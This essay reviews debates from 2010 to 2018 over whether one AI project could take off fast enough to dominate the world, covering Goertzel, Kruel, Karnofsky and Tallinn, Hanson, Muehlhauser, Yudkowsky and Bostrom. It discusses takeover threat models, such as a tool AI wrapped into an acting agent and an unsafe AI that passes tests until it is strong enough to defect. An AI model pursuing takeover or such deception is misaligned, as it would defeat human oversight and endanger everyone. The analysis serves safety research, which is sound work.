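Another difficulty is that the last stage of the plan requires humanity to be able to pause, but Goertzel wrote in the same essay that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. He also worried that "nasty people" would take early AGIs and use them for destruction, or hurry to build a superhuman one. If a single project can take off, a collective decision to wait works only if every capable project obeys it. Goertzel's plan therefore also depends on how far one project can get ahead of the others, although he did not say so.

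He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real computer has to assume some physics, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into an exact goal that a proof could use. He also suspected that any AGI running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. He thought one of his own designs, GOLEM, might be a path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. These are good reasons not to wait for a proof, but they do not make AGI safer. Someone who accepted Goertzel's third and fourth premises and then came to believe that proofs are impossible would have to conclude that every AGI anyone can build is dangerous.

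### Kruel asks for the numbers

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, had already asked the site's readers *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation) and received more than 500 comments. He also drew attention to Goertzel's essay, and the person who posted the link on Less Wrong, under the heading *Ben Goertzel* (2010), thanked him for it.

Three days after the essay appeared, Kruel (2010) posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. He wanted the Institute, or anyone else who believed the Scary Idea, to write out the reasoning that had made Friendly AI their top priority, with probabilities and an explanation of where they came from. He listed nine uncertainties for the document to cover, including how likely gradual, controllable development is compared with an intelligence explosion, and whether superhuman intelligence would be a serious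 danger if technologies such as advanced nanotechnology did not yet exist. These two correspond to speed and dominance. Locality was not on the list, although Kruel named Hanson among the informed people who disagreed with the Institute.

As examples of the kind of work he had in mind, he cited Hanson's estimate of the odds that we live in a computer simulation and an assessment by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok of whether deflecting asteroids is worth the money. In the comments, a writer who was evidently Kruel explained that the numbers did not have to pass academic review. He would have been satisfied with a formula that let readers enter their own guesses.

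One commenter objected that nobody has data on these questions, or will have any until AGI either destroys us or doesn't. Any numbers, the commenter argued, would be rough guesses that mostly gave the Institute's opponents something to attack. That is a fair objection to the numbers, but a formula would still have shown readers which premises the conclusion depends on, which Goertzel had just had to work out for himself.

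Goertzel predicted in a signed comment that a formal version would produce such a broad spread of probabilities that nobody could conclude much from it. He thought it would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI. One reader questioned his and Kruel's claim that Nick Bostrom rejected the Institute's view. Another recalled that Bostrom put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20% if AI arrived by 2100. If the recollection is right, Bostrom did disagree that disaster was highly likely, but he still thought the risk was substantial.

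Commenters in the thread could also have used numbers to settle some of their disagreements. One argued that starting an AI with a 0.1% chance of killing everybody is morally the same as killing 6.5 million people. Another replied that, by the same arithmetic, it would be wrong not to start the AI if it also had a 0.2% chance of saving everybody.

The most useful comment reduced the premise to a claim about where the difficulty of AGI lies. If most of the difficulty comes before the first working system, progress will be slow until some team builds one and very fast afterwards. The commenter thought AGI researchers found this hard to believe because they saw the problems up close. The researchers imagined a Manhattan Project, with enough resources to take care of safety. Someone who expected a single missing insight would instead imagine something like the Wright brothers' first flight at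 Kitty Hawk, with AGI built by a few people in a basement without the resources for much safety work.

Other readers replied that first prototypes usually achieve little, and that decades often pass before they have any wide effect, while people improve them and build the infrastructure the prototypes need. One reader countered that Kitty Hawk would have gone differently if aeroplanes had been as much better than people at designing aeroplanes as they are at flying.

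Another reader suggested that progress could speed up even if the problems stayed just as hard, because a human-level AI would make researchers cheap. This speedup would be less local than one from getting over the hump, which would leave one team alone in the lead until another followed. Cheap researchers would speed up everyone who could buy or rent them, and Hanson expected firms to sell them.

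### Karnofsky's call with Tallinn and Amodei

Karnofsky was at first more sympathetic to the Institute than his later critique suggests. In his February 2011 interview with its staff, published by GiveWell, he said he agreed with many of their most controversial views. He accepted that an Unfriendly AI could end humanity, and that a Friendly one would be "astronomically beneficial" if somebody could create it first. He doubted that this team would succeed in doing so with its approach. He also refused to support a project just because it had a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and the staff agreed with him. He thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

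Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited paraphrase of their 10 May call, which Dario Amodei also joined, together with six weeks of emails. Karnofsky began one set of questions by saying that the Institute's work would be relevant only if a hard takeoff happened much as the Institute envisaged.

Karnofsky had two reasons to doubt that it would. First, he expected a person working with a computer to surpass unaided people in every field, including the study of intelligence, before a computer did so alone. People would therefore probably have much better tools for thinking about AGI before anybody could build one, and these tools would make the Institute's work obsolete. He compared developing safety tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before people used the internet. Second, somebody might use a computer to gain control of some other extremely powerful technology before anybody built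 an AGI.

Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but he still put the probability of a hard takeoff this century "in double digits". He suggested that they spend a day going through the evidence behind their estimates. Karnofsky gave no figure for a hard takeoff, then or in the emails.

Amodei suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might, within a few years, discover something that changed everybody's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely for most such companies, though not for Google, and said he would look first to neuroscientists and AGI startups. Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that this comparison assumed they understood the situation better than they did. There might be no bomb, he said, or it might look nothing like what they expected, or their attempts to defuse it might be what was most likely to set it off.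 He found the concepts of "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

Amodei's doubt does not depend on how fast or how local a takeoff would be. One AI could outgrow the world in a week and still have no goal that people would recognise as Friendly or Unfriendly. His doubt weakens the case for developing a theory of Friendliness in 2011, but it does not make AGI any less dangerous, since an AGI unlike the one people expect could still do harm.

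Tallinn answered by pointing to how human intelligence has changed the planet over the last hundred thousand years. He could not imagine building systems that exceed us as we exceed insects without the world changing completely, so he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who called the Institute's work useless. This is a reasonable argument for expecting an enormous change, but it does not show that a single project would cause it, because it took billions of people to transform the planet.

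Karnofsky then asked why people could not build a machine that only reports what would happen if they took various actions. Tallinn worried that the machine might do harm while working out the answer, for example by converting the planet into computing hardware, and that nobody could easily rule this out if it could rewrite its own code. Karnofsky replied that this added another assumption, because the Institute now needed a hard takeoff that consisted of a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn accepted that there were other kinds of hard takeoff, such as uploaded scientists quickly building an AGI of their own, but he thought all of them were dangerous because nobody could correct or reverse them.

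In an email two days later, Karnofsky recalled that on the phone they had defined a hard takeoff as one that gives people no time to react. An economy-wide takeoff could also meet this definition if it were fast enough. Tallinn's double-digit estimate is therefore about the speed of takeoff, and doesn't show how likely he thought it was that one project would end up ahead of all the others.

### A Google Maps for taking over the world

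In the emails, Karnofsky developed his reporting machine into what he called the "Google Maps AGI", or GMAGI. Google Maps displays the best route but does not drive the car, and the user can ask for another route or ignore it. Karnofsky sketched the AGI as a few lines of code that take the user's goal, predict the result of each action on a list, score the results and report the best action. He argued that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

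He thought such a machine might appear overnight without improving itself. Once people knew how to make computers do arithmetic, computers almost immediately became far better at it than people, because they carried out human methods faster and more reliably. If researchers understood how people turn data into predictions, they could run that method on better hardware and get a similar jump in ability.

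Tallinn thought the danger lay in the prediction step. He also argued that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries out the answer. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the adviser for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program would probably be easy. He had already said that the machine would be enormously dangerous, mainly because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

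On 25 May Tallinn asked what would happen if several groups had these machines and each was under pressure to make its own the most powerful. Karnofsky's answer makes it harder to describe him as a critic of the premise. He said his reporting machine was the most likely version of the basement scenario, and that switching one on a day before anyone else would be a decisive advantage. Its owner could quickly develop superweapons and take control of the world, including everybody else who was trying to build an AGI. He wrote that, with or without self-modification, "the first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins." In June he imagined having such a machine himself and being confident of at least a week's head start, which he thought would be plenty.

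Hanson had doubted that even a year's lead in brain emulation would be enough to take over the world. Karnofsky thought a day's lead might be enough, even without recursive self-improvement. But he doubted that the winner would be a machine that had rewritten itself and was pursuing its own goals.

The distinction mattered to him because the research he was evaluating was about the machine's goals. If a person controls the winning machine, the outcome depends on that person. A greedy person would not use a theory of Friendliness, while a well-meaning person could consult the machine safely and even ask it about Friendliness.

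Tallinn thought developers would soon ask the machine to improve its own code, since this was the obvious way to make it more powerful. Karnofsky answered that he would be afraid to, and would ask for weapons and medicines first. This is less convincing given his own view that a day's lead would decide everything. A developer who suspects that a rival is a few hours behind would then have a strong reason to stop reading reports and let the machine act. Karnofsky returned to this race for power in 2012. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to let the machine act would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was to prevent people from launching unsafe AIs. That is a good reply to the Institute's request for money, but it doesn't show that the danger is any smaller.

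They also disagreed about whether an AGI could improve its own way of thinking. Karnofsky pointed out that the human method of prediction evolved through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which an AGI could not repeat. Tallinn replied that human thinking is probably far from the best possible, because it evolved recently, from poor materials, and under selection for the survival of genes rather than for clear thought. He expected a non-human mind to find many easy improvements. Karnofsky ended by giving both outcomes a substantial probability.

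Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Karnofsky did not find this unreasonable, so they did not disagree about timing. When Karnofsky called AGI very far off, he meant that people would first invent a great many revolutionary specialised programs, however quickly they did so. One of these might be a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman only at philosophy and could soon redo everything the Institute had done. Tallinn objected that Karnofsky could not simply postulate such a program. Most of the developers of specialised AI Tallinn had talked to did not even know about the safety problem.

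### Who needs more assumptions

On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position, which he took to be at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a reporting machine, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% merely because there were so many "ands", and probably below 1% after considering the evidence.

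Karnofsky replied that this was close to his intuitions but not quite his position. He thought the most likely outcome was that specialised AI would overtake the Institute's work before anybody built an AGI. Another very strong possibility, he thought, was that they had the whole framework wrong, as Amodei had suggested. He gave most of the remaining probability to the reporting machine.

This answers Tallinn's charge better than it may seem to. Suppose that Karnofsky gave 60% to specialised AI coming first, 25% to a mistaken framework, and 12% to the reporting machine. (The figures are invented, since he gave none.) That leaves 3% for the future the Institute was preparing for, and halving his estimate for the reporting machine would raise it only to 9%. The Institute's work could become irrelevant in several ways, and Karnofsky needed only one of them to happen. In 2008, Yudkowsky had used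 the same kind of reasoning to defend a hard takeoff, offering several arguments and saying that one would be enough. Karnofsky wrote that anyone can restate a prediction so that it looks like a long chain of conditions, and that he and Tallinn each saw the other's scenario as the one that needed the chain.

### The "discrete jump"

The last of the three main objections in Karnofsky's public critique of May 2012 concerns the premise. He wrote that the Institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked, and that the relevance of Friendliness theory depended heavily on a "discrete jump". He found this jump unlikely, and as far as he could tell nobody had publicly argued that it was likely. By AGI he meant a system that outdoes people in every relevant way, but computers already outdid people in some ways, and the number of those ways kept growing.

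Karnofsky describes a jump from specialised programs to a general machine. Like Goertzel's gradual stretch, this jump lies mostly below the point where a takeoff begins. If there is no jump, people will have used powerful specialised programs for years before AGI arrives. By then they may be able to prepare for AGI far better, or the world may have changed so much that a theory from 2012 is no longer useful.

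He thought that even if there were a jump, the resulting AGI might make the theory pointless. Programmers seldom test separately whether software is intelligent and whether it does what people want. As far as Karnofsky knew, IBM's programmers could judge Watson's intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Developers who built an AGI this way might build in good behaviour as they went. This works as long as people can judge the results, but it does not address the Institute's fear that an unsafe AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so, because such an AI would pass the same tests.

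Karnofsky thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. His estimate covers anything that might make the distinction irrelevant, including Amodei's possibility and the chance that useful software is friendly anyway, as well as the chance that no discrete jump happens. It therefore doesn't imply that he gave a discrete jump less than a 10% chance.

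Karnofsky used the same figure elsewhere in the critique. He thought that if the Institute built what it believed to be a Friendly AGI, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, switching it on would still lead to disaster with a probability of over 90%. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers, even after decades of practice, often prove a system secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky added that the AGI might misunderstand the world even if it had the right goals.

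This objection uses local fast takeoff against the Institute. If the first AGI will be too powerful for anyone to correct, its designers have to get everything right without ever testing it, and Karnofsky did not believe that people can do this. The premise makes a theory of Friendliness urgent but a slightly mistaken theory nearly worthless. An imperfect theory would be much more useful if other AIs could contain a faulty AI.

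His other main objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows its calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought AGI probably could too. He added that self-improving programs did not seem to have caused many explosions so far. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both published replies later that year, and Karnofsky came to take the risk more seriously.

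After his three main objections, Karnofsky listed some lesser doubts. He suggested that AGI might be too distant to matter yet, or less powerful than the Institute supposed, and that even an extremely powerful Unfriendly AI might prefer to negotiate with people. He observed that people are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, do not care about their welfare and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. He thought people might well prefer an honest deal with mosquitoes if one were possible.

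Commenters on Goertzel's essay had already argued about such deals. One noted under *Ben Goertzel* that an AI better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them, because it cannot do everything at once. Others answered that this holds only if the AI cannot turn its trading partners into something more productive. A sufficiently powerful AI might do that to people, though people cannot do it to one another.

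Karnofsky wrote that if these lesser doubts had been his only ones, he would have found the Institute's case strong, meaning likely enough to be worth investing in. One of them, the doubt about AGI's power, concerns dominance, which the Institute's case requires. He evidently thought dominance uncertain, but not so uncertain that a donor should give up on the case. This fits his emails, in which the first person to switch on a powerful adviser takes over the world. Critics who doubt that one AI could dominate would therefore do much better to quote Hanson than Karnofsky.

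### Two readers of the debate book

Two academics responded briefly to the 2013 book of the debate and disagreed with each other. In a post for Econlib (2013), Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it ever came, would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner" and give nobody a dramatic first-mover advantage. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

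Caplan gave two reasons for his doubts. Clever adults do not generally become cleverer with time, even if they study intelligence for a living, and self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers of the post replied that a person cannot edit a brain as a program might edit its own code, and that self-improvement could level off far above human ability. Both replies seem right. In any case, Caplan's reasons concern whether an AI could improve itself much, and he gave none for thinking that the improvements would be decentralised.

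Olle Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book. But in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, he was unsure how well Yudkowsky had answered the example of Engelbart's tools. A better word processor helps researchers write, so it helps them develop an even better one. Häggström asked why this had not set off an intelligence explosion.

One answer is that writing makes up perhaps 2% of research, whereas the thinking done in an AI's "brain" might make up 90%. Eliminating the time spent writing would speed up research by only about 2%, while eliminating the time spent thinking would make it ten times faster. The remaining 10% would then limit further gains, so Häggström suspected that the AI's improvement would also fizzle out, only later, unless the AI found ways to speed up that work too.

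Tenfold growth is large, but far less than the many doublings Yudkowsky expected. The remaining 10% also involves the trade Hanson described, because it includes equipment and supplies that a project may have to buy from outside firms.

The table compares these critics with Hanson.

| Critic | What the critic doubted | What the critic accepted | Part of local fast takeoff in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
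| Hanson | One project could keep its gains and outgrow everybody else | Superintelligent machines, and much faster economic growth | Mainly locality |
| Goertzel | A hard takeoff could come before people had studied capable AGIs | A hard takeoff is possible | Speed, mostly below human level |
| Kruel | Outsiders could judge the case without a written derivation | The world needs an organisation like the Institute | He asked about speed and dominance |
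| Amodei | "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" would describe real AI | Caution about dangerous possibilities makes sense | None |
| Karnofsky | AGI would come suddenly, and as an agent that rewrites itself | A day's lead with a tool AI could be decisive | Speed, mostly below human level |
| Caplan | Superintelligence would come at all | People can imagine it | Speed and locality, if it did come |
| Häggström | Yudkowsky had fully answered the word-processor example | Yudkowsky's arguments were mostly the better ones | Speed |

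These critics did not all find the premise independently. Goertzel cited Hanson, Kruel was responding to Goertzel, and Caplan and Häggström were reviewing a book about the dispute. Goertzel was building an AGI and Karnofsky advised donors, but both had read a great deal of what the Institute's supporters had written, and each reported that he could not find a clear public argument for the leap the case depended on.

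## Whether the premise was hidden, and how the Institute answered

Yudkowsky stated the premise in December 2008 and spent weeks defending it, almost two years before Goertzel complained that he could find no clear argument for the Scary Idea. Whether the premise was hidden depends on whether "hidden" means that the Institute never stated it, stated it without defending it, or defended it only where a newcomer would not look.

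### What the Institute had published

In a 2008 chapter for an academic audience, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky compared AI to the first nuclear reactor. The reactor's chain reaction kept dying out until the builders passed a threshold, after which it grew by itself, and he argued that an AI might make a similar jump in intelligence. He thought large jumps were probable, but he also assumed them because this was the cautious way to plan. That makes sense for speed, since a precaution that works against a sudden jump should usually work against a slow rise too. It makes less sense for locality, because a plan for one dominant AI may be of little use if thousands of firms each build their own.

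The table compares this chapter with the Institute's other main texts.

| Text | What the writers state | What they argue for | Where a newcomer would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk (2008) | An AI may suddenly become far more intelligent | Speed, at length; little on whether rivals would share the gains | An academic book on global catastrophes |
| Yudkowsky's posts in the debate with Hanson (2008) | The whole premise | Speed, locality and dominance | A blog and its comments; a book from 2013 |
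| The Jane Street debate (2011) | The whole premise | Mostly speed and locality | A live event; the 2013 book has a transcript |
| The short summary by MIRI | Self-improving AI leaves human abilities far behind | Speed, briefly; little on rival projects | The Institute's website |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to machines far beyond humanity | Speed; little on rival projects | An academic book on the singularity |

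The Institute clearly did state the premise. Yudkowsky had used the word "local" for it since the first week of the debate with Hanson, but by 2016 people associated the word with Hanson. Muehlhauser then described Hanson as one of the best-informed critics of "what he calls a 'local' intelligence explosion".

The charge that the Institute stated the premise without defending it is wrong about the 2008 posts but largely right about the short summary. In the web version, MIRI describes Good's cascade of self-improvements, then says it aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe "should such an event eventually occur". A reader can agree that someone should prepare for such an event without learning why it is likely or why it would happen inside one project.

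The third charge, that newcomers would not find the defence, is the most accurate. Karnofsky is a good test because he tried much harder than most newcomers would. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and everything the Institute's supporters had pointed him to as relevant. They had recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as the clearest and most recent account of "the basics". The chapter discusses an intelligence explosion but contains no sustained argument that one project would keep the gains. Yudkowsky had made that argument in posts such as "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", and some of its most important points in comments under other people's posts. The Institute did not collect the debate into a book until 2013, after both Goertzel and Karnofsky had published their criticisms.

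Some of the Institute's reasoning was not public. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser wrote that Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book would "barely scratch the surface" of what researchers had worked out in conversation. But Karnofsky had talked at great length with the Institute's supporters and found that their private arguments left the same questions open as their public ones.

None of this suggests that the Institute tried to conceal the premise. It published Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, which gives Hanson, the Institute's most persistent critic, about as much space as Yudkowsky, its own researcher. But readers of the Institute's introductions could easily miss the premise, which was known to people who had followed a blog in late 2008.

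### What "geographically local" means

Muehlhauser and Salamon write that they will not assume that early AIs will be "geographically local". A reader looking for the premise could mistakenly take this to mean that their argument does not need a local takeoff.

The sentence comes from a list of things that people often say a machine cannot have or do. Muehlhauser and Salamon also decline to assume that intelligent machines will be conscious, run on conventionally designed computers, or be easy to separate from a body. To set aside well-known philosophical objections to AI, they point out that it does not require these properties. "Geographically local" here means in one place.

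A local takeoff does not have to happen in one physical place, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that takes over computers across the internet. AI development could also be concentrated in one city without a local takeoff, if a hundred firms there copied one another's work every week. So we can't tell from the sentence whether Muehlhauser and Salamon expected a single dominant project.

Their account of the danger does not clearly depend on one machine overpowering the others. They imagine machines that surpass people at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy, and conclude that "we would not be in a position to negotiate with them". This compares machines only with people. If the machines' goals were bad enough, a large population of them might be as hard to bargain with as a single one.

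Hanson argued that the remedy proposed in their chapter required more assumptions than the fear behind it. His short response appeared in the same book, and a LessWrong contributor later reproduced it as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*. He thought the fear had little to do with machines. As change speeds up, people increasingly live alongside descendants who are more powerful and have different values, and this would cause conflict even if the descendants were biological. But the proposed solution, an AI with a clearly specified set of desirable goals, would work only if such a transparent design were an early and efficient kind of AI. All the teams designing AIs would also have to agree to use good values, or the first successful team would have to use good values and then stop all the others.

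If the first team can stop all the others, it has the dominance that local fast takeoff is supposed to produce. Universal agreement would make that dominance unnecessary, but Muehlhauser and Salamon would then need to explain how competing companies and governments could reach such an agreement. So someone could accept their account of the danger and reject the premise, but would have to replace part of their remedy.

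Hanson's comparison with children is less convincing. He called the attempt to fix an AI's values in advance "value totalitarianism" and compared it to brainwashing. The contributor who reproduced his response objected that we could also call a computer virus our descendant without being obliged to treat it as one. Developers have to give an AI some design, and leaving its values to chance is also a choice. This objection does not affect Hanson's point about the other teams.

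### The replies of 2012

The Institute's staff had several chances to defend the premise that year, the first being the dialogue with Goertzel that began on 13 January. Muehlhauser opened with a list of points on which he thought they agreed, including that AGI would completely transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff". Goertzel's essay had questioned whether a hard takeoff could come before people had studied capable AGIs, but both men could accept this wording without settling that question.

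Muehlhauser then suggested that their real disagreement was about how to reason. He asked Goertzel about a tweet that quoted William Burroughs calling rational thought a failed experiment. Goertzel said he had mostly found it funny, but he did doubt that probability theory was the one correct way for a mind with limited computing power to think. They then discussed consciousness, the foundations of probability and whether people have psychic powers. Goertzel strongly suspected that they do. Some of this bears on how far to trust long chains of reasoning about AI, but none of it explains why one AI project would leave the rest behind.

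When Karnofsky showed him a draft of his critique, Muehlhauser agreed that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He gave the distinction between tools and agents as an example of a complaint that nobody had answered clearly, and said he was working on both kinds. Karnofsky counted this response significantly in the Institute's favour.

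In his full reply, later in 2012, Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague. He quoted Chris Hallquist, a writer who had tried to describe Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and found that he was left with very little, even after filling the gaps with his best guesses. Muehlhauser explained that writing out hundreds of arguments and answers to objections takes a great deal of time and money. Quoting Hallquist was a notable concession, because Yudkowsky had defended the premise most fully in that debate.

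On the takeoff itself, Muehlhauser wrote that many people thought the Institute's mission depended on a hard takeoff, and that he could see why. The organisation called itself the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had spent a long time arguing for a hard takeoff, and its research summary described the risk in terms of recursive self-improvement. But he said the case did not depend on it, and offered this one instead:

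1. Machine intelligences will eventually perform most tasks.
2. They will not necessarily do things we like.
3. People can do things now that make it more likely that they will.
4. People should do those things now.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons for urgency: the research might take a long time, developers had strong incentives to build AI and weak ones to consider its risks, AI might not be far away, and machines might become dominant surprisingly quickly. Only the last concerns takeoff. His argument has no step in which one AGI becomes unstoppable, but it also reaches a more modest conclusion than the six-step argument Karnofsky had criticised, recommending only that people start work now.

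Muehlhauser added that a sudden change might not require an intelligence explosion. If computers become powerful enough for AI before anybody knows how to program it, plenty of suitable hardware will be available when somebody does. The world might then go from one autonomous AI to ten billion as fast as people can copy software. That takes about 33 doublings, so if each AI could be running a second copy within an hour, it would take less than a day and a half. He did not discuss who would own the copies. If the first project sold them to everyone, this would be a very fast economy-wide takeoff. It would be local only if the project kept control of the copies, and the project would then need some way to obtain most of the world's hardware.

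This was the best answer the Institute gave in 2012, because it explained why people who doubted the premise might still worry. It also confirms Karnofsky's complaint about the published case. Muehlhauser said he had greatly compressed the argument from an outline for a paper that he, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead had lacked the resources to write. So the Institute had not yet published a full version of the argument that did not depend on a hard takeoff.

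Other parts of the reply relied on something like the premise. Muehlhauser called AI the most important risk partly because a Friendly superintelligence could prevent every other existential catastrophe, perhaps for billions of years. To do that, it would have to stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous weapon or another dangerous AI. Many Friendly AIs working together might manage it, but he did not describe how they would come to cooperate. He also warned that even if six teams were careful to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. By then the other six would have had powerful AI for some time, so the seventh team's agent would have to overtake them all or find a weapon they could not defend against. The second possibility requires attack to be much easier than defence, but it does not require a takeoff.

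Karnofsky had also objected that later inventions would make the Institute's work obsolete. Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what a Friendly AI team would do. Part of the team's expertise would be judging which research was likely to remain relevant, so it would not commit itself to one theory. In the comments, Karnofsky accepted that several of his criticisms had less force against an organisation with such a broad mission. But he thought a broader mission required stronger evidence that the Institute was impressive.

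Yudkowsky answered separately in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. He said he would discuss only the one of Karnofsky's many subjects that needed a personal answer from him. He argued that a machine that only recommends plans would be harder to make safe than it sounds. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky thought that the people who could foresee such failures were the same specialists the Institute wanted to recruit for Friendly AI.

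He also doubted Karnofsky's suggestion that researchers might get a superhuman adviser by running the human method of prediction on faster hardware. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to develop a program that could solve any position in 20. People found those solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software that used a better method than their natural way of planning. An adviser that could do as well would need to be able to do original research and write its own programs.

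This part of the reply comes closest to the premise. If Yudkowsky was right, a very powerful adviser would have many of the skills needed to improve AI, even if nobody asked it to improve itself. But he did not discuss whether the first group to own one would stay ahead, or whether AGI would arrive in the "discrete jump" that Karnofsky doubted.

Yudkowsky defended the Institute's earlier silence about tools by listing researchers and writers who had not regarded them as the obvious answer, including Good, Marvin Minsky and Demis Hassabis. Other people kept proposing different solutions, and he asked Karnofsky to have some compassion for an organisation that had not yet discussed them all. That is a reasonable excuse for not having discussed tool AI, but it would be a poor excuse for not explaining local takeoff, because the Institute could hardly expect others to identify the assumptions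 in its own case.

In 2013 the Institute began to answer more systematically. It released Yudkowsky's 40,000-word technical report on the returns an AI might get from investing in its own intelligence. The announcement, *New report* (2013), described the report as a "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate with Hanson.

### Bostrom's two chapters

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the premise explicit in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated speed and dominance as separate questions, giving one chapter to how fast a takeoff might be and the next to whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A later chapter covers a world in which no single project wins.

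Bostrom defined the takeoff by three levels of ability. A system reaches the "human baseline" when it matches one adult with access to ordinary information and technology. At the "crossover", its own efforts become the main source of its further improvement. It reaches the "civilization baseline" when it matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one.

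He expressed the rate of improvement as

d*I*/d*t* = *D* / *R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *D* is the amount of skilled design effort going into improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. While people supply a steady effort, *I* rises steadily if *R* stays the same. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so *D* rises with *I* and growth becomes exponential. It becomes faster still if *R* falls. The equation describes one system, however, just as Shulman's model of emulation research had contained only one project.

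Bostrom linked the speed of a takeoff to a single winner by comparing the takeoff's length with the time between one project and the next. In past races for nuclear weapons and rockets, countries usually reached the same point years apart. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. With a four-year lead, even a three-year takeoff would end before the second project's began, but with a one-month lead, the takeoff would have to finish within weeks. Bostrom also argued that an AI whose parts all shared its goals could keep secrets better than an organisation of people with their own goals. He concluded that without extensive cooperation beforehand, one project would probably take off alone and form a "singleton", a single power that makes the world's most important decisions.

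Hanson read the book that year and was disappointed. He praised its analysis of what would follow from an intelligence explosion, but he thought Bostrom had assumed that readers would find a local one likely enough to be worth 300 pages. He looked through a few dozen reviews and found only two, both by readers on Goodreads, that mentioned the problem.

He asked again how a small project could improve software faster than everyone else combined. Feedback would not explain it, since better software would also help people outside the project write still better software. Secrecy would stop others from building on the project's work, but it would also deprive the project of income from selling that work. As in 2011, he set aside Bostrom's list of the advantages digital minds have over brains, because all software shares them.

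Hanson based this on his view that a mind does many tasks well because it has thousands of good parts, or modules, so a much better mind needs better versions of most of them. He considered this far too much work for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets. He imagined somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that a powerful "industry" was coming and that it would involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square to make everyone bow down. Hanson again made an exception for brain emulations, which he thought might bring a sudden gain.

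He also noticed that the two baselines in Bostrom's graph of the takeoff are flat, as if the rest of the world did not grow while the project improved. This would make little difference at the world's usual rate of growth, since an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by only about 26% in five. But Hanson expected advances in AI to speed up the rest of the world too, in which case a project could pass the civilization of 2014 and still be far behind the civilization of its own time.

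Hanson overstated his case when he said Bostrom gave no argument. Bostrom had argued for a quick takeoff and explained why it would favour whoever started first. His explanation works well if rival projects are separate and each has to reach the crossover alone, but not if they all trade with a software industry that is itself accelerating. Bostrom did not show that the second case was unlikely. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) noted that some researchers still doubted that one AI project could rapidly outstrip all its competitors, and he gave Hanson as his example.

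## Whether the danger remains if many AIs advance together

Hanson's criticism left open whether an economy full of advanced AIs would be safe. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also expected AI to advance gradually and in many places at once, but he thought people might still lose control of it. He had worked with Muehlhauser on the 2012 outline of a case that did not need a hard takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls him the new holder of the "gradualist torch". Hanson's version of gradualism had become less relevant because it began with uploaded human brains, and machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading.

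### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. His argument for the gradual version runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the thing itself.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the economy, and would give its owners almost as much military power.
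3. So the world will have changed enormously before anybody builds an extremely intelligent AI, and whoever builds the first one will have rivals that are nearly as strong.

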